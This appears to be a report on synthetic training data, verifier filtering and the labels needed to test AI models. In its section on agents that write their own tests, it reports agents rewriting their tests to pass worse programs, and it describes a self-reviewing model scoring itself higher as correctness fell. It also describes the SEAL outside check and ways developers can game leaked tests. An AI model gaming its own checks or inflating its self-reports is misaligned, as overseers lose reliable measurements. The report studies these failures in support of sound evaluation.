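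The order in which synthetic and real data are used can also matter. In *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026), mixing the two throughout training left an error that more training did not remove. Training on the synthetic data first and the real data afterwards reduced this error, although low-quality synthetic data did harm even in that order. A developer with a small certified dataset may therefore get more from it by using it at the end of training.

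### Filtering synthetic data with an outside verifier

A developer can also filter synthetic data before training on it. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own output. In each round, a separate program kept the 10% of images that looked most real. The generator's final score was 21.17 on a scale where lower is better, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Without the filter, the images became much worse. The filter had been trained on the same 60,000 real images, so the method still depended on real data.

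Yi and colleagues proved for linear models that repeated filtering by a biased verifier pulls the model towards the verifier's estimate. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11, and each round halves the distance between the model's estimate and the verifier's. A model that starts at 14 improves, moving to 12.5, then 11.75, and finally settling near 11. A model that starts at 10.2 also ends up near 11, so it gets worse. If M's relatives filter M's training data, M may therefore inherit their mistakes even if the filter removes a lot of bad text.

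The verifier also has to check the right thing. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, repeatedly trained code-writing models on programs the models had written, using 5,000 per round. Some runs used fixed outside checks, such as whether a program compiled, and others let the model review its own work. Every method left the models worse than at the start. The outside checks kept the programs runnable and sometimes slowed the decline, but a program can compile and still do the wrong job. In the clearest failure of self-review, the model gave its programs higher and higher scores while fewer of them were correct.

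Stricter filtering does not always help. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, showed this for linear models even when the verifier knows the truth exactly. A strict verifier accepts fewer examples, and under some conditions most of them are ones the model already handles well. But if the whole model is updated and the filter is strict enough relative to the noise in the synthetic data, each round shrinks the original error by a roughly constant factor. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) adds that an organisation that filters against its own narrow data can remove the variety that later rounds need.

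### Training without certificates

Developers already train successfully on text that nobody has certified as human-made. According to *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (2026), virtually all leading language models now train on synthetic data.

*It's All Training* (2026) goes further and trains models entirely on synthetic text. Its pipeline turned 58,698 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and reasoning. The researchers trained a model with about 600 million parameters on this text, and two otherwise identical models for comparison, one on Wikipedia itself and one on educational PDFs. Both comparison models also received a short second stage of training in answering questions. The synthetic-data model beat them by 16 to 17 percentage points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 points on open-ended ones. Removing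 the reasoning left the multiple-choice score almost unchanged, so the reasoning did not explain that result.

If wholly synthetic data can train a better model than human text can with the same amount of compute, a certificate of human authorship is a poor guide to how useful a document is for training. A developer would do better to spend its money on choosing good sources and filtering the output.

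The pipeline still depended on people. Volunteers had written the articles and selected most of them as important. A leading language model, presumably trained on a great deal of human text, supplied examples of questions and reasoning. The resulting models also did badly on some tests of broad knowledge from the web.

This suggests certifying the source texts instead of the whole training set. They came to about 80 million tokens, or roughly 60 million words. At the writing-room rate of 8 cents a word, writing that much from scratch would cost about $4.8 million, compared with $80 billion for a trillion words. Text from a dated archive would cost far less.

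Human origin matters more if the developer wants a model to reflect how people talk or think. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* found that generated conversations used realistic words but contained far too few of the fragments and messy constructions of real speech. Training a small model on examples from real conversations brought its output closer to real speech. Certified data would also help a developer build a checker that shares as little as possible with M, since a model's output can carry its traits in ways no filter detects.

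### Why a test needs true labels

A model trained on imperfect data can still turn out well. To check whether it did, the verifier needs true labels, which are correct answers that do not come from the model.

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, proved a limit on what a verifier can learn about a model's calibration without human-made data. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 90% of the questions it answers with 90% confidence. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

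The proof compares two cases. Suppose M answers 1,000 questions, each with 90% confidence. In the first case, 900 answers are right, so the calibration error is 0. In the second, M gives the same answers but all 1,000 are wrong, so the error is 0.9. The questions, the answers, the stated confidence and M's weights are identical in both cases. Assessments by any other model that reads the answers without knowing which are right are also identical.

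A method that uses only this evidence must give the same estimate, v, in both cases. Its error is v in the first case and 0.9 − v in the second. These errors add up to 0.9, so at least one is 0.45 or more. More questions, more computing power or a cleverer judge would not help, because the evidence would still be the same in both cases.

Wang states the general limit as one half. The published proof uses a case in which accuracy exceeds confidence by 100 percentage points, which is impossible unless the model's confidence is zero. In the version above, confidence exceeds accuracy, and the limit approaches one half as the model's confidence approaches 100%. The argument also works for smaller gaps. If M is right on 80% of the questions in the second case, any estimate without labels is off by at least 0.05 in one of the two cases.

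The theorem covers only the worst case. A verifier who can assume something about the questions may be able to rule out the second case. For example, a judge that is right on 95% of similar questions would probably disagree with M often if all M's answers were wrong. But the verifier would need labels to measure the judge's accuracy, and could not be sure that it would be the same on new questions.

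Evidence without labels can be useful for other purposes. In Wang's experiments, three models' confidence helped predict which answers were right, but for two of them it did not reliably show how far off the confidence was. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* that asking a model the same question several times has a similar weakness, because a model that has learned a mistake thoroughly will repeat it every time.

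True labels can come from a program's output, a laboratory measurement or a proof checker, as well as from people. Certified human labels are necessary when the right answer depends on human judgement, such as whether a reply is insulting or whether advice would mislead a patient.

### Agents that write their own tests

The theorem assumes that the model has no control over the test. Some AI agents now improve their own programs and write the tests used to decide whether to keep each change. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied such agents using seven models and five Atari games in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*.

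Each agent started with a few tests and a weak program for playing a game. It could rewrite both in each of ten rounds. The researchers then measured the final program's score in 30 complete games that the agent never saw, under slightly different conditions, such as the game sometimes repeating the previous move.

All 35 combinations of model and game ended with a score of at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agents' own tests, but 15 of the 35 final programs played worse than random moves. GPT-5.5 had a perfect score on its own tests in all five games, yet its program scored 0 in Seaquest, where random moves score about 68.

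Some agents never found a good strategy. Others found one but later overwrote it and changed their tests to suit the new program. Rules that stopped the agents from weakening their tests, or required a new program to beat a trivial one, did not reliably help.

Guo and colleagues propose a Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop (SEAL), an outside test that the agent can neither change nor see. After each round, SEAL runs the old and new programs on the same hidden games. If the new program is clearly worse, SEAL discards it and its tests and restores the previous version. The agent learns only whether SEAL accepted the change. The table gives average final scores in Breakout, where random moves score 1.7 and the human reference score is 30.5.

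| Model | No protection | Agent's own tests decide, with rollback | SEAL | SEAL with its scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | Ran out of time | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

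SEAL did best or tied for best with every model. Revealing its scores never improved the result and sometimes removed most of the benefit. In three other games, SEAL improved the final score in 9 of 12 comparisons, tied in 2 and did slightly worse in 1.

These averages come from only three runs per model, and the results varied widely. The main comparison also gave some methods more attempts than others. When Guo and colleagues equalised the attempts for four models, the average was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 when the agent's own tests decided whether to roll back, and 15.4 with SEAL. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from being able to restore an earlier version, and the rest came from the outside test.

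SEAL can also make mistakes because it tests only a sample of games. In one run it accepted a change that raised its own score from 12.7 to 14.2, while the score in the researchers' final evaluation fell from 17.6 to 13.8. The experiments support keeping part of a test outside the agent's control, but they do not show that people have to write that part, because SEAL scores programs automatically and uses no human labels.

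### How many certified items a test needs

Suppose certified people labeled a 300-item test and M passes every item. The verifier can then say with 95% confidence that M's failure rate is at most about 1%, because a model that failed more often would pass all 300 less than 5% of the time. This is the same calculation as for false training segments. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of items gives the approximate limit. If M fails one item, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

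The table shows what larger tests would cost at two assumed prices. A routine label costs $2, for three minutes of an annotator's time at $40 an hour. An expert label costs $200, for an hour of the expert's time.

| Items, with no failures | Failure rate at most (95% confidence) | Routine labels | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | $600 | $60,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $6,000 | $600,000 |
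| 30,000 | 0.01% | $60,000 | $6 million |

A budget of $100,000 would buy 500 expert labels, enough to put an upper limit of 0.6% on the failure rate if no failures are found. Human labels are therefore affordable for finding common failures but not for ruling out failures that occur once in a million items, which would take about 3 million labeled items.

The limit applies only to the kind of use the verifier randomly sampled. A test of 300 exam questions gives no limit on failures in long conversations. The limit also holds only if M behaves the same way in the test as in use and the people recognise every failure. If they recognise only 80% of failures, the limit for 300 items rises from 1% to about 1.25%.

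A model can help choose which answers people should label, but it cannot replace a random sample. Suppose a model screens 100,000 of M's answers and marks 1,000 as suspicious. People label all of those and a random 300 of the other 99,000. Even if none of the 300 are failures, the unlabeled answers could still contain almost 1,000 failures that the screening model missed.

Measuring calibration takes more labels than measuring accuracy. In Wang's formula, the typical uncertainty is (Lε/m)^(1/3), ignoring a constant factor, where ε is the model's error rate, m is the number of labels and L limits how sharply the calibration gap can change with confidence. With ε at 0.15 and L at 1, 250 labels give an uncertainty of about 0.084. If the verifier can choose which confidence levels to test, the formula becomes √(ε/m) and the uncertainty falls to about 0.024. A verifier with few certified labels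 should therefore choose them after seeing the model's confidence.

### When some labels come from a model

Now suppose that T has 1,000 questions and M gets 100 of them wrong, an error rate of 10%. The annotation firm promises human labels, but its workers secretly get 40% of them from a model that always agrees with M. The 600 human labels expose about 60 errors. The other 400 expose none, because they repeat M's mistakes. M's error rate therefore appears to be about 6%.

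In general, if a share c of the labels comes from such a model, a true error rate of e is measured as (1 − c) × e. A model less similar to M hides fewer of M's mistakes. If it repeats only half of them and makes none of its own, the measured error rate in this example is 8%. A model that makes different mistakes can also raise the measured rate by marking M's correct answers as wrong.

A share of 40% is plausible. It lies within the early estimate by Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West for medical summaries by crowd workers, although later studies found much lower rates on some platforms. Contamination also weakens a perfect score. If 40% of 300 labels merely agree with M, only 180 items test it, and a test with no failures limits the failure rate to about 1.65%. A verifier who doesn't know about the contamination would still report a limit of 1%.

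More labels from the same source would not fix this. A test of 100,000 questions would very precisely estimate the error rate at 6% when it is really 10%. The verifier can instead have supervised people relabel a random sample. In the example, 4% of all the labels are false, so relabelling 74 items gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false label. At $2 each, the new labels would cost $148, plus supervision.

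### Judging work beyond people's skill

A certificate shows that a person made a label, but that person may not have been able to judge the answer. Suppose experts mislabel 5% of a set of yes-or-no questions and a model M is wrong on 1%. If their mistakes are independent, M will disagree with the experts on 5.9% of the questions, and the experts will be wrong in about five in six of those disagreements. A second panel could review the disagreements, but it would not see the questions that M and the first panel both got wrong.

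In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect such problems to grow because machines are becoming cheaper while human checking still takes time. They also argue that automating junior jobs will leave fewer people with the experience to become expert checkers. They call using AI to check AI a tempting shortcut that produces false confidence. They base their argument on an economic model and have not measured how quickly the supply of experts is shrinking.

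Verifiers can test M on work that people would struggle to do themselves. They can choose tasks whose results are easier to check than to produce, such as making a schedule without clashes. They can also build a test around answers they already know. For example, an engineer who could not find every flaw in a large program can still plant 50 flaws in it and count how many M finds, though planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. For long tasks, people can check individual steps, provided that the steps together cover the whole task.

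For some questions, such as whether a novel 20-year economic plan is wise, none of these methods is possible. Certified labels would then record what people think of M's plan. That may be useful to know, but a verifier should not treat them as true labels.

### Keeping test items secret

If the test items leak, a developer can train M on them, and a perfect score will no longer put an upper bound on M's failure rate on new items. The auditor can commit to the items with a hash and run the test inside a TEE, as in the double-blind test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. This hides the items from the developer as long as the hardware is sound.

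The people who write and label the items can leak them too. The auditor could give each person only a small share of the items, have them work on computers without internet access, and draw the final test at random from a larger pool.

Test results also reveal information, even if nobody sees the items. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of M, each with a true failure rate of 10% but with different mistakes, and tests them all on the same 300 items. The best version will typically have a measured failure rate of about 7% by luck alone. The developer could then release that version and report its score honestly.

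SEAL limits this by answering only yes or no, but an agent that can try many times can still learn from those answers. It is safer to use one set of certified items to choose between versions and a fresh set for the final test. The auditor should give the developer only one attempt at the fresh set, and should replace any items whose content or individual results it has disclosed.
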